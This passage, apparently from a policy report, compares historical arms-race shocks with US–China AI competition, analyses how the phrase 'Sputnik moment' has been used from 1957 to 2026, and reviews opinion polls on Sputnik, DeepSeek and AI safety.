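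Being behind affects what a government will accept more than whether it will talk. The leading country favors a freeze, which the trailing country sees as a demand to stay behind. That fits Moscow's response to the Baruch Plan, Germany's refusal to accept a smaller fleet, and the Soviet wish in 1970 to stay free to test MIRVs. The freeze on launchers became possible once the Soviet Union had caught up in their number. China is a partial exception because it agreed to an AI dialogue while behind, but the dialogue freezes nothing. The 1963 test ban treaty is a better exception, since the Soviet Union signed it after carrying out fewer tests than the United States, though it could go on testing underground.

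Whether a state has a quick counter-move affects how fast and in what form it responds. Truman could pursue a hydrogen bomb, Asquith could build more battleships, and Eisenhower could launch a satellite on a spare Army rocket. The counter-move need not remove the original threat, as the hydrogen bomb did nothing to take away the Soviet atomic bomb. But the Soviet Union had no quick answer to Hiroshima and still raced for four years to build its own bomb, and the United States deployed MIRVs during the SALT negotiations. The availability of a counter-move therefore did not by itself determine whether states raced or negotiated.

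Ease of verification helps explain what rivals agreed to limit, but it does badly at predicting whether they will agree at all. When rivals agreed to limits, they covered explosions in the air, anti-missile sites and launchers, which each side could check from outside, and left out underground tests and warheads. Foreign observers could count battleships before 1914, and Fermi and Rabi thought a hydrogen-bomb test could be detected, but neither case led to a deal. The AI agreement of September 2026 avoids the problem of verifying limits because neither government promised to build less of anything.

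The two cases without a working channel, the Soviet test of 1949 and DeepSeek, both led to competition without talks. But Britain and Germany raced despite having ample diplomatic channels. A channel can also result from the wish to talk, as in 1958, when a conference of experts first met about three months after Eisenhower proposed it. Bad relations do not necessarily prevent agreement. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, concludes from a range of past agreements that arms control has been possible in both tense and calm periods. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed SALT by only a little over a year.

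In every case, someone at home gained from alarm, so that condition cannot separate the races from the negotiations. It is more useful to ask whether anyone with influence gained from restraint. Eisenhower's new science advisers wanted a test ban, and McNamara wanted to avoid the cost of a missile shield. By 1969 people around Chicago, Seattle and Boston were protesting against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and the American programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. Nixon could then offer Moscow limits on a system he might have lost anyway. In 1949, however, the president's official scientific advisers and most of the atomic commissioners favoured restraint but lost.

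### Attack and defence

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and each state can tell the other's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. He measured how easy defending is by what a state must spend to offset each extra dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If fifty cents is enough, a state responds to a rival's extra $100 million by spending $50 million, the rival responds with $25 million, and their combined extra spending never exceeds $200 million. If the offset costs two dollars, each response is twice as large as the one before, and the race continues until one side runs out of money.

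This theory explains the anti-missile case best. Attack was cheaper than defence, so a shield would have led to more warheads and then to a bigger shield, and both governments could foresee this. Each side also felt safe because it could destroy the other's cities in reply, so a shield was threatening even though it was defensive. McNamara could not persuade Kosygin of this in 1967, but the Soviet government had accepted it by 1972. The theory does not explain why the two sides failed to limit MIRVs, the cheap offensive weapon that made the shield pointless.

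The theory fits the battleship case reasonably well. Britain imported much of its food and needed a fleet strong enough to break a blockade, and any fleet that strong could also cut off German trade. But negotiators found the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons hard to use. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, each country tended to argue that the weapons it relied on were defensive.

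The offense-defense balance explains Castle Bravo least well. Fallout harmed people whether the bomb belonged to an attacker or a defender, and the treaty that followed did little to change that balance.

### Verification and spying

Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that distrust alone cannot explain the lack of agreements, because enough inspection would make cheating visible. They argue that inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. Monitoring must therefore be good enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the bargain. If the least monitoring that deters cheating is more than the most a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

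Rivals can agree to limit a weapon when each side can monitor it from a distance, because neither then has to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 this way. Battleships were huge, took years to build and sat in open yards. A French delegate remarked that it was hard to lay a keel "without the world knowing it". Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and only inspectors could tell. Britain refused inspectors partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen.

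Coe and Vaynman's model fits SALT and the 1963 treaty very well, including the omission of warheads and underground tests. It also fits the Baruch Plan, which would have required a secretive government to admit foreign inspectors. It explains the *Dreadnought* race least well. The model predicts a deal whenever states can monitor each other well enough on their own, and the battleships of 1909 were as large and slow to build as those of 1922. The 1909 naval scare is a partial defence of the model, because the Admiralty did not trust its own count of German ships. But the politics had changed by 1922. Germany had lost its fleet, Britain was in debt, and the United States could outbuild everyone.

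Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important their cases are, not what share of the spending fear of spying explains.

Negotiators can sometimes find ways to verify compliance while exposing fewer secrets. In the 1980s the Americans first proposed inspections of Soviet missile plants at any time and place, then realised that they could not accept the same at home. They designed a sensor for the gate of one Soviet factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The 1987 treaty that abolished a class of medium-range missiles relied on it. No such sensor exists yet for AI, so a government that wanted to know what a rival's model could do would probably need access to the model itself.

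### Civilian and military uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the overlap between civilian and military technology, which made aircraft so hard to limit. It assesses 24 weapons technologies on how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely armies and industries use the technology. If the versions look alike, rivals need close inspection to catch cheating, and if the technology is also widely used, inspectors will also learn about much else. The paper finds the best prospects for agreement on technologies with recognisable military versions and few uses. It finds almost no agreements on technologies such as drones and cyber weapons, which are widely used and have military versions that are hard to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

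Early satellites, and long-range missiles after 1970, had the combination of features that makes cooperation easier. The 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit did not include inspections, because American officials thought they could recognise such a weapon without them. Satellites may therefore have been easier to cooperate over than Washington's reaction to Sputnik suggests. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also disable one, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly.

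The 1972 missile freeze is a useful test of Vaynman and Volpe's theory because Coe and Vaynman explain the same case differently. Coe and Vaynman attribute the freeze to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to changes in the missiles. In a 1962 estimate, American analysts had already located the main Soviet space facilities but noted that the space and missile programmes used the same rockets and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets were larger and stood on well-known pads, so analysts could easily tell them apart. The timing favours Vaynman and Volpe, since the United States had good satellite photographs before 1964. But SALT also limited launchers, an easier task than limiting missiles, and by then the Soviet Union was no longer far behind. Any of these three changes might have been enough.

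The Baruch Plan is the hardest case for Vaynman and Volpe's argument. They class nuclear technology as having military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, but so few uses overall that states can tolerate inspections, as most did after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Yet the Baruch Plan, which dealt with the same technology, failed to produce an agreement in 1946. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters when other things are equal, and other conditions in 1946 were not equal.

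They expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable", but suggest that governments might do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities. The talks that followed Mythos are consistent with this. An incident channel deals with what an AI system has done and doesn't limit what either country can build. It is also a more limited form of cooperation than the 1963 treaty.

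### Prestige

Barnhart (2022) argues in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* that countries enter some races more for prestige than for security. By this definition, a country has prestige if everyone thinks that everyone thinks it has some admired quality. Only a few countries can be admired for the same thing, so one country's success reduces the prestige of others. Countries in such races favour achievements that are exclusive, visible and easy for non-experts to understand, whether or not they are militarily useful. Matching a rival is often enough for security, but a country that wants to look pre-eminent has to be ahead.

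Sputnik fits the prestige explanation almost perfectly. The satellite itself was harmless, and people all over the world could follow it in the news. The missiles behind it raised a real security concern, which is why Eisenhower separated the two. At its height, the American space effort took more than 4 percent of the federal budget, most of it to land men on the Moon, where there was nothing to defend. AlphaGo fits in part. It was a first, the audience was enormous, and the Chinese authorities did not want people to watch their champion lose. Barnhart's earlier dissertation, *Prestige, Humiliation and International Politics*, also found that states are more willing to pay for prestige after a public humiliation. But China responded with an industrial plan that set targets for chips and factories, which would do little to impress the public.

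MIRVs fit this theory worst. Nobody outside the two governments could see how many warheads a missile carried, and few voters could have explained why the number mattered, yet both governments spent heavily on MIRVs.

### Domestic politics

The last explanation is domestic politics. A shock helps people who already want something, such as a bigger navy or the presidency, and the stronger those people are, the larger the response. This explains the 1909 scare best. The German threat was real, but the Admiralty asked for six ships and got eight, which is hard to explain without the campaign in the press and Parliament. The missile gap has a similar history, as does much of Washington's response to DeepSeek, in which politicians mostly drew conclusions they already held.

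Rendall and colleagues apply the argument to AI as a whole. They see little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, and they cite research that traces the story of such a race almost entirely to people and companies linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which they compare to earlier groups that had privileged information and an interest in exaggerating foreign threats. They add that a government bent on winning would hardly keep loosening its controls on chips. That is a fair point about the government, but companies can race without the government, and public statements are a weak guide to what Chinese laboratories intend.

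Domestic change can also help negotiators. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that a new leader or social unrest makes rivals uncertain about each other, which can make arms control possible. The test ban is a plausible example. Moscow first proposed one two years after Stalin died, and his successors had their own reasons to appear friendlier abroad.

Domestic politics explains the Soviet response to the atomic bomb least well. Stalin faced no opposition party or independent press, and he could have ignored any arms manufacturer. Within two weeks of Hiroshima, he ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, before anyone had offered him an agreement.

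## Text analysis: how "Sputnik moment" is used and misused

In all nine shocks from the *Dreadnought* to Mythos, someone at home gained from alarm. Since 2011 American politicians, generals and investors have often tried to raise alarm by calling an event a "Sputnik moment". Researchers who study such language collect speeches, official documents and online posts, and ask what each speaker says is in danger and wants done about it. Many use securitization theory.

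### How an issue becomes a threat to survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Waever and other researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed securitization theory in the 1990s. They noticed that governments do not reserve emergency measures for the largest dangers. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorism, but only terrorism has led governments to suspend civil rights and fight wars.

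The process has five parts, and Lyndon Johnson's campaign after Sputnik can illustrate them. A speaker with some authority, here the Senate majority leader, names something that has a right to survive, usually the nation, and a threat to its survival, which for Johnson was Soviet control of space. An audience, in his case Congress and the voters, then has to accept the claim. If it does, the speaker can take exceptional measures that the audience would not normally allow.

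Buzan and Waever treat the speaker's claim as an act, like saying "I do" at a wedding. Both acts need someone else's consent, so a claim that no audience has yet accepted is only a "securitizing move". Josh Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China remained only a securitizing move because Congress ignored it.

The fifth part is the hardest to apply. In their 1998 book with Jaap de Wilde, Buzan and Waever wrote that securitization takes politics "beyond the established rules of the game". Hardly any of the response to Sputnik did. NASA and the education act went through the usual committee hearings, amendments and presidential signature. In *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, Floyd reviews a long dispute over whether a securitization has to produce emergency measures to count as successful. If it does, Sputnik hardly qualifies, and DeepSeek certainly doesn't. If a large and sudden change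 in ordinary policy is enough, Sputnik is a clear case, and DeepSeek is a partial one because of the bans on using it on government devices.

### A threat to the nation or to humanity

A speaker can also say that humanity is in danger. Buzan and Waever originally expected most securitization to happen between states, because nations easily see each other as threats, while someone who speaks for all of humanity has trouble finding an audience. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Waever, 2009) introduced the idea of macrosecuritization for claims that reach above the level of single states.

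The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied why warnings that a technology threatens humanity usually fail to produce cooperation. His dissertation, summarized on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, compares the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, and AI since 2014. Leaders who believe that a technology threatens humanity have reason to accept shared rules, while those who believe that a rival's use of it threatens their nation will naturally want to build more of it. Sears concluded that the second belief wins when fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the danger itself.

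He named three conditions that decide between them: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups on each side are, and what leaders personally believe. These conditions matter because they can be judged beforehand, whereas his main finding, that the great powers act for humanity when they agree to, is nearly true by definition. In 1946 all three pointed to failure. The American monopoly on the bomb would not last, opponents of sharing atomic secrets were strong in Congress, and Stalin had already ordered a bomb.

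Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, go further and conclude that no attempt to treat nuclear weapons or climate change this way has succeeded. That seems too strict in the case of nuclear fallout. The campaign against testing never put the survival of humanity above national defence, but it helped end atmospheric tests.

Speakers often combine a warning about a danger to everyone with a call to stay ahead of a rival. Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", which made AI safety a reason to stay ahead of China. Anthropic had made a similar argument on the page that announced Project Glasswing.

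### The phrase from 2011 to 2026

President Barack Obama gave the phrase its best-known modern use in his State of the Union address on 25 January 2011. "This is our generation's Sputnik moment," he told Congress, and asked for more spending on biomedical research, information technology and clean energy. He mentioned that China had just acquired the world's fastest computer, but there had been no comparable shock that winter, and he was using the memory of Sputnik to promote a budget.

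In the summer of 2021, China tested a hypersonic weapon that travelled around much of the earth before gliding towards its target. That October, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Bloomberg Television that he did not know if it was "quite a Sputnik moment" but that it was very close. China's foreign ministry said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. Of all the modern uses, Milley's fits the original best, since a rocket had again demonstrated something about a rival's ability to deliver nuclear weapons, yet he hedged the comparison more than Obama did.

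On 26 January 2025, the day before American technology shares fell, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that DeepSeek's R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". CJR, a journalism magazine, noted that much of the press also covered the model mainly as a contest between countries. Two days after Andreessen's post, Chuck Schumer used the phrase in the Senate. By then, people were applying it even to a commercial product, with no satellite, weapon or government programme involved.

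Chinese writers have used the comparison too. Kai-Fu Lee described AlphaGo as a Sputnik moment for China. In 2026, when the phrase mostly referred to Chinese successes, state media began to reject it. Shao (2026), in *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset*, a Xinhua column of 26 June, called it a grudging compliment that feeds anxiety and "cutthroat competition", and thought the United States and China should compete more like runners on a track than boxers in a ring. On 13 July, People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) proposed "DeepSeek Moment" as a better term. It argued that Sputnik came out of a military standoff in which each bloc kept its technology to itself, whereas DeepSeek gave its model away and followed a Chinese tradition of sharing benefits.

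The second argument has some merit, since the Soviet Union did not publish its rocket designs. But both columns appeared in English, for foreign readers, six to nine weeks after a friendly summit. In February 2025 Xinhua had told Chinese readers that R1 put China in the lead, with America following. China's government also called for a "first-mover advantage" in its 2017 plan, so it can't really claim that its research was never meant to outcompete rivals.

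### What studies of the texts have found

The most useful study of this kind compares how people in both countries wrote about R1's release. Liu and Widder gathered texts from the months that followed: American government documents, articles on Xinhua's website, Reddit discussions, and posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They then identified the dominant way each source described national sovereignty, the scale of computing, and openness.

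On sovereignty, the study compared what each group said about Nvidia's H800 chip, on which DeepSeek had trained its models. American officials described the chip as a gap in export controls and concluded that the controls should be tighter. Xinhua's site presented it as evidence of a failed blockade, saying that sanctions had forced Chinese companies to innovate. Reddit users mostly discussed Nvidia's share price. Chinese engineers on Zhihu, who knew how the model worked, gave the least triumphant reading of R1. They were proud of DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

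Liu and Widder argue more broadly that race talk and the physical world reinforce each other. Officials use the race to justify a restriction, a budget or a new institution, which other officials then cite as proof that there is a race. Chip controls led to the H800, a Chinese laboratory did well with it, and that success became the argument for more controls. The belief that better AI always needs more computing was reinforced in a similar way. R1 seemed to contradict it, but American officials answered that cheap Chinese models made it more urgent to build data centres and power plants.

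For some officials, that response was probably a refusal to learn from evidence. It could also have been reasonable, because reasoning models like R1 need a lot of computing when people use them, so a cheaper model can increase total demand for chips. We cannot tell which it was from the texts alone. The comparison is also uneven, because a state news agency does a different job from a congressional committee, and the users of Reddit and Zhihu are not representative of the public.

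Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, used a more formal method on American texts alone. They chose 25 documents and statements from government departments, scientific and technical groups, CNN and The New York Times. They marked passages with thirty codes such as "risk", "threat" and "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together. They wanted to separate the language of threat, in which a named enemy endangers the nation and justifies secrecy or emergency powers, from the language of risk, in which harm may come from many sources and the answer is regulation, monitoring and margins of safety.

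"Risk" appeared 1,135 times in the 25 texts and "threat" 383 times. The code for regulation appeared together with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times, so it was about three times as likely to accompany "risk", even allowing for how much more common that word is. "Adversary" tended to appear with "militarization". Government departments described AI differently depending on their job, while most of the scientific groups described it as a danger to humanity. Two of the texts did not treat AI as a security matter.

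Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should prefer the language of risk because it supports lasting cooperation. Their main example, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, was the clearest case of risk language in the collection, yet Trump cancelled it on his first day in office, which shows how little the wording protects a policy. The sample is also small and hand-picked, and long documents contribute far more coded passages than short ones.

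Computers can analyze far more text than people can, but less accurately. In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Bei Zhang (2025) studied 20,037 posts about AI ethics on Weibo, a Chinese social network, from August 2023 to the launch of R1. One program grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, and another estimated the emotion in each post. Official accounts mostly promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users expressed eight distinct emotions and were often satirical. Such programs tend to misread satire, and censors had removed some posts before anyone could count them, but the result is another reason not to treat Xinhua's reporting as Chinese public opinion.

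### Is the race story Western?

People began warning about AI race rhetoric almost as soon as it appeared. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, dated November 2017, four months after China published its AI plan, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of a real race from the dangers of merely talking as if there were one. They warned that both could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they asked researchers to find other ways of talking about the technology. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) made a similar case to a Washington audience, arguing that the greater danger was countries rushing out unsafe systems because they thought they were in a race.

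Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, arguing that the story of a US–China race to decisive AI superiority came almost entirely from the West. Rendall and colleagues relied on this research when they doubted that China was racing. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote him as accepting that AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader keeps its advantage indefinitely. However, he disputed that Beijing was acting on that belief.

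Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives evidence against the idea that China is racing to build human-level AI. China's AI Plus plan aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort would require. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese laboratories, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

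This is good evidence about the Chinese government, though a state with a secret programme would not put it in a five-year plan. It is weaker evidence about Chinese companies, several of whose chief executives have said they want to build human-level AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translates a September post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He expected AI to replace him within a year, and thought holding back would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on. Liu was worried about competitors, Anthropic above all, and did not write about defeating America. So the claim that the story is Western holds for a race between governments, but engineers in both countries describe a race between companies.

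### Four ways the comparison misleads

People who compare an event with Sputnik often call it a surprise when specialists had expected it. Xinhua described DeepSeek's R1 as *héng kōng chū shì*, an "arrival out of nowhere", but DeepSeek had released a preview of the model in November 2024. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a 2025 commentary by Huw Roberts for the British defence think tank, adds that Western companies already knew and had tried many of DeepSeek's techniques. People made the same mistake about Sputnik itself, which the CIA had expected within the year. An announcement that surprises investors or senators may give the government little new information, in which case the right response is to inform the senators.

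It is also easy to treat a commercial product as a weapon. On 21 January 2025, the day after R1 came out, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War." The rocket that carried Sputnik could carry a warhead, so a launch was direct evidence about Soviet missiles. R1 could write code and solve mathematics problems. Armies can use such a model, and American senators later cited reports that China's did, but the evidence for military use has to come from what an army does with the model, not from the model's score on a mathematics contest.

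Under Roberts's stricter test, an event is a Sputnik moment only if a rival has surpassed American abilities. He thought this might happen slowly, as China put cheap AI to better use in its factories and cities, or suddenly, if Chinese scientists succeeded with a different approach, such as AI modelled on the brain. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to meeting this test in July 2026 than R1 had, since it beat the best American models at one kind of programming. But K3 is a conventional large language model, so it fits neither of Roberts's scenarios.

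Speakers seeking funding recall what went well after 1957. Obama told Congress that by investing in research and education the country had "unleashed a wave of innovation". He left out the missile gap and the rapid growth in research spending before the launch. People's Daily Online did the opposite, describing only an "all-out military and space race" and leaving out the education act and the scientists who persuaded Eisenhower to support test-ban talks.

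The phrase, and race talk in general, can help people win government funding or promote a business. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", meaning a crash programme to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report quoted by Transformer. OpenAI's 2025 submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than thirty times and brought it into every proposal, including one for weaker copyright limits on training data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake in AI, and soon afterwards started an investment fund that grew to more than $1.5 billion.

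These interests don't prove that the speakers were insincere, since someone who really expects a race will also lobby for it and invest in it. Transformer has an interest too, which it discloses. Its main funder has close links to Anthropic, which uses the China argument to support chip controls. Such interests are a reason to check claims against other sources. The intelligence official checked Altman's claim and found no evidence for it.

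### In defence of the phrase

The best argument for talking about Sputnik moments is that the original one led to a great deal of funding for teaching and science. It got the National Defense Education Act through Congress after years of stalled school bills. Some critics of Buzan and Waever make a similar argument more generally, using climate change as an example. They argue that a problem may be so serious that a government ought to declare an emergency, because ordinary politics will never provide the money.

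Obama's attempt did not work. Republicans had just taken the House, and in August 2011 he signed a law that capped most of the budget Congress sets each year. Federal research funding was lower in 2013 than in 2011. Appeals to fear of China worked better in 2022, when Congress provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry in a law its sponsors presented as an answer to Beijing. The law also promised much more for general science but did not provide the money, and Congress later funded only part of it. The phrase seems to help when a bill is ready and both parties already fear the rival, and then mostly for the parts of the bill that look like defence, so it may be a poor way to argue for better schools.

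### Does race talk change policy?

Race talk was common in Washington well before DeepSeek released R1. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from both parties, including a House Republican's statement at a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". President Biden said in his farewell address, five days before the release, that America, not China, had to lead in AI. The paper argues that this rhetoric led Congress to sacrifice regulation at home.

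The strongest evidence against a direct effect on policy is that people have used the same story to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to justify keeping advanced chips out of China, on the theory that the first country to build human-level AI would dominate. Trump's officials used it to justify selling chips to China, on the theory that America wins if the world runs on American technology. Anthropic wanted to win the race by restricting sales, and Nvidia by making them. The story does affect how people must argue for their policies, so a senator who thinks an AI rule is good for children also has to explain why it won't help Beijing.

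Race talk has also preceded decisions without clearly causing them. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill that September, but he said he did so because it judged models by their size and cost instead of by the dangers of their use. The Pentagon's request for AI money grew from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, after years of warnings from contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI, but that was still about 0.2 percent of its total request. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz asked whether American investment matched what the military said about AI, which was still a fair question six years later.

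A more worrying possibility is that such talk changes what the rival believes. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay that applies Sears's ideas to AI, argues that describing a contest between nations as unavoidable helps to bring it about. There is some evidence for this, but it is thin. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 action plan, which opened by saying that the United States was in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. But that is one remark, reported second-hand, and Beijing proposed a global AI organisation later that week. Chinese records of who lost which argument, and why, would settle the question.

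Text analysis can date a phrase, trace who repeated it and show that a politician made the same demands before the shock as after. It is much less able to show that an audience was persuaded or that the speaker believed what he said. Researchers who search for "Sputnik moment" also find only the events that somebody called one. They have no common standard for interpreting what they find, so two careful readers can classify the same speech differently. E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* makes this complaint about method in its title.

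A stronger design would take every member of Congress who spoke about AI in 2024 and 2025, code the speeches without knowing their dates, and compare them with the members' votes before and after R1. If those who began to talk of a race also changed their votes, the language probably had some effect. Even then, their motives would remain unknown. Eisenhower's public request for extra defence money, read alone, suggests that he thought the country needed all of it, and only Goodpaster's private note shows otherwise.

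## Polls and survey experiments: what shocks do to opinion

Eisenhower privately thought that most of the extra defence money he requested in December 1957 was meant to calm the public. Polls on Sputnik taken from October onward suggest that Americans were calmer than he feared. Later polls can be used to check how alarmed the public was by DeepSeek and Mythos. Survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different messages before questioning them, can also show whether talk of a race changes people's opinions.

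### Was there a panic in 1957?

The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the Sputnik polls a year later at a seminar recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). Six months before the launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. In Baltimore, 60 percent had heard of satellites but only about 17 percent had a realistic idea of what they were, and weeks of newspaper science coverage after the launch hardly raised that share. Gallup found that Sputnik had surprised only about half of respondents. When the Baltimore pollsters asked how the Russians had done it, 54 percent did not know.

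Few people were alarmed. In the Opinion Research Corporation's sample, 13 percent thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level with the Soviet Union. Gallup found that 60 percent expected the United States to make the next great advance. Some of this calm was based on a mistake. In a Minnesota poll, 65 percent thought the United States could put up a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet launch, but it took almost four months.

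These figures give qualified support to Yanek Mieczkowski's view that there was no mass panic. Michael gave no sample sizes, and several of the polls covered a single city or state. Gallup's finding that half its respondents saw a blow to American prestige came only from Washington and Chicago. Samuel Lubell, a journalist who interviewed voters, thought people in New Jersey were hiding some misgivings and wanted the country to start catching up.

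Michael concluded that any trauma "occurred in Washington and not among the general public", and that politicians there took their cue from the newspapers. The New York Times had given the Sputnik launch a three-row headline, while the Milwaukee Sentinel ran a short article on page three. On his account, politicians who read papers like the Times overestimated how worried voters were and believed they were following public opinion.

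It is harder to establish whether the politicians then alarmed the public. According to American Heritage, Gallup soon found that half of all Americans believed the Soviets were ahead in missiles and long-distance rockets. But in the earlier poll, the 13 percent and the 36 percent already added up to 49 percent who thought the country was behind in some way. The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them can't establish that alarm rose.

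Opinion abroad may have worried Eisenhower's advisers more than opinion at home. Within two weeks of Sputnik's launch, the United States Information Agency's informal analysis, *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), reported that allies were concerned about the military balance and that American prestige was badly damaged.

*Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions* traces polls on spaceflight through the 1960s and finds that a majority of Americans consistently thought the Apollo programme was not worth its cost. The only exception was a poll taken around the time of the Moon landing.

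### DeepSeek and the race with China

The opinion site Issues & Insights commissioned a poll of 1,478 adults that began two days after American technology shares fell, and published the results as *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?* (2025). Sixty percent were very or somewhat concerned that China might overtake the United States in AI. Asked whether the government should invest more in AI "to stay competitive with China", 54 percent said yes and 30 percent said no.

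Many of these people were probably not thinking of DeepSeek. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted for the advocacy group on 13–15 February, found that 57 percent of 2,076 registered voters had never heard of the company. Only 17 percent called themselves at least somewhat familiar with it. If 60 percent were worried about China and 43 percent had heard of DeepSeek, at least one person in six was worried without having heard of the company. In a Caltech sample of registered voters, 42 percent were aware of it.

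ARI also told respondents that China's latest models were on par with American ones and asked them to choose one of three reactions. Forty-seven percent chose a threat to national security, 30 percent harm to the economy, and 23 percent were not concerned. Yet when asked about America's ability to compete in technology, 47 percent were optimistic and 34 percent concerned, which suggests that Americans still had some of the confidence they showed in 1957.

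The belief that China was ahead was also older than R1. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, 52 percent rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46 percent said the same of American research. In a panel of 2,000 surveyed in spring 2025 for RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that the worry is about China in general and not about AI.

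By June 2026, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 percent thought the United States was, according to a survey of 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). But *People around the world see a winner on AI*, a Politico article from the same month, reported a Public First poll in which just over half of American respondents saw the United States as the dominant AI power. The gap is likely because Pew let people answer that the two were equal (18 percent) or that they weren't sure (33 percent). Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Clear majorities in 11 of those countries put China ahead, though The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* notes that they did not trust China more.

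American support for engaging with China rose in 2025, which suggests that R1 did not turn the public towards confrontation. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) surveyed Americans on 18–30 July and found a majority for cooperation and engagement. *Popular support* (Zhang, 2025), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports the figure as 53 percent, up from 40 percent in 2024. The tariff war that spring may have had more to do with the change than AI did. Before the Beijing summit of 2026, American Compass, a conservative think tank, found that Americans wanted a deal on economic cooperation by 66 percent to 12 but opposed selling China the most advanced chips.

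### Caution before and after the shocks

In polls, Americans' preference for AI safety over speed changed little after DeepSeek. In June 2024, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over being the first country to have extremely powerful AI, according to TIME. In 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80 percent said yes and 9 percent preferred speed, although 79 percent also thought it important for America to have the most advanced AI. That December, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured care and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

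Change Research asked voters similar questions in March 2025 (2,299 respondents) and April 2026 (2,702 respondents). Both times, a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if they somewhat weakened America's competitive position (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*). The questions were not identical, so small differences between the two results are not evidence that opinion changed.

The best comparison across both recent shocks comes from two surveys by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. It finished the first, *AIPI Toplines* (2025), on 21 January 2025, six days before the market fell. It carried out the second, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), two months after the Mythos announcement. The table gives percentages.

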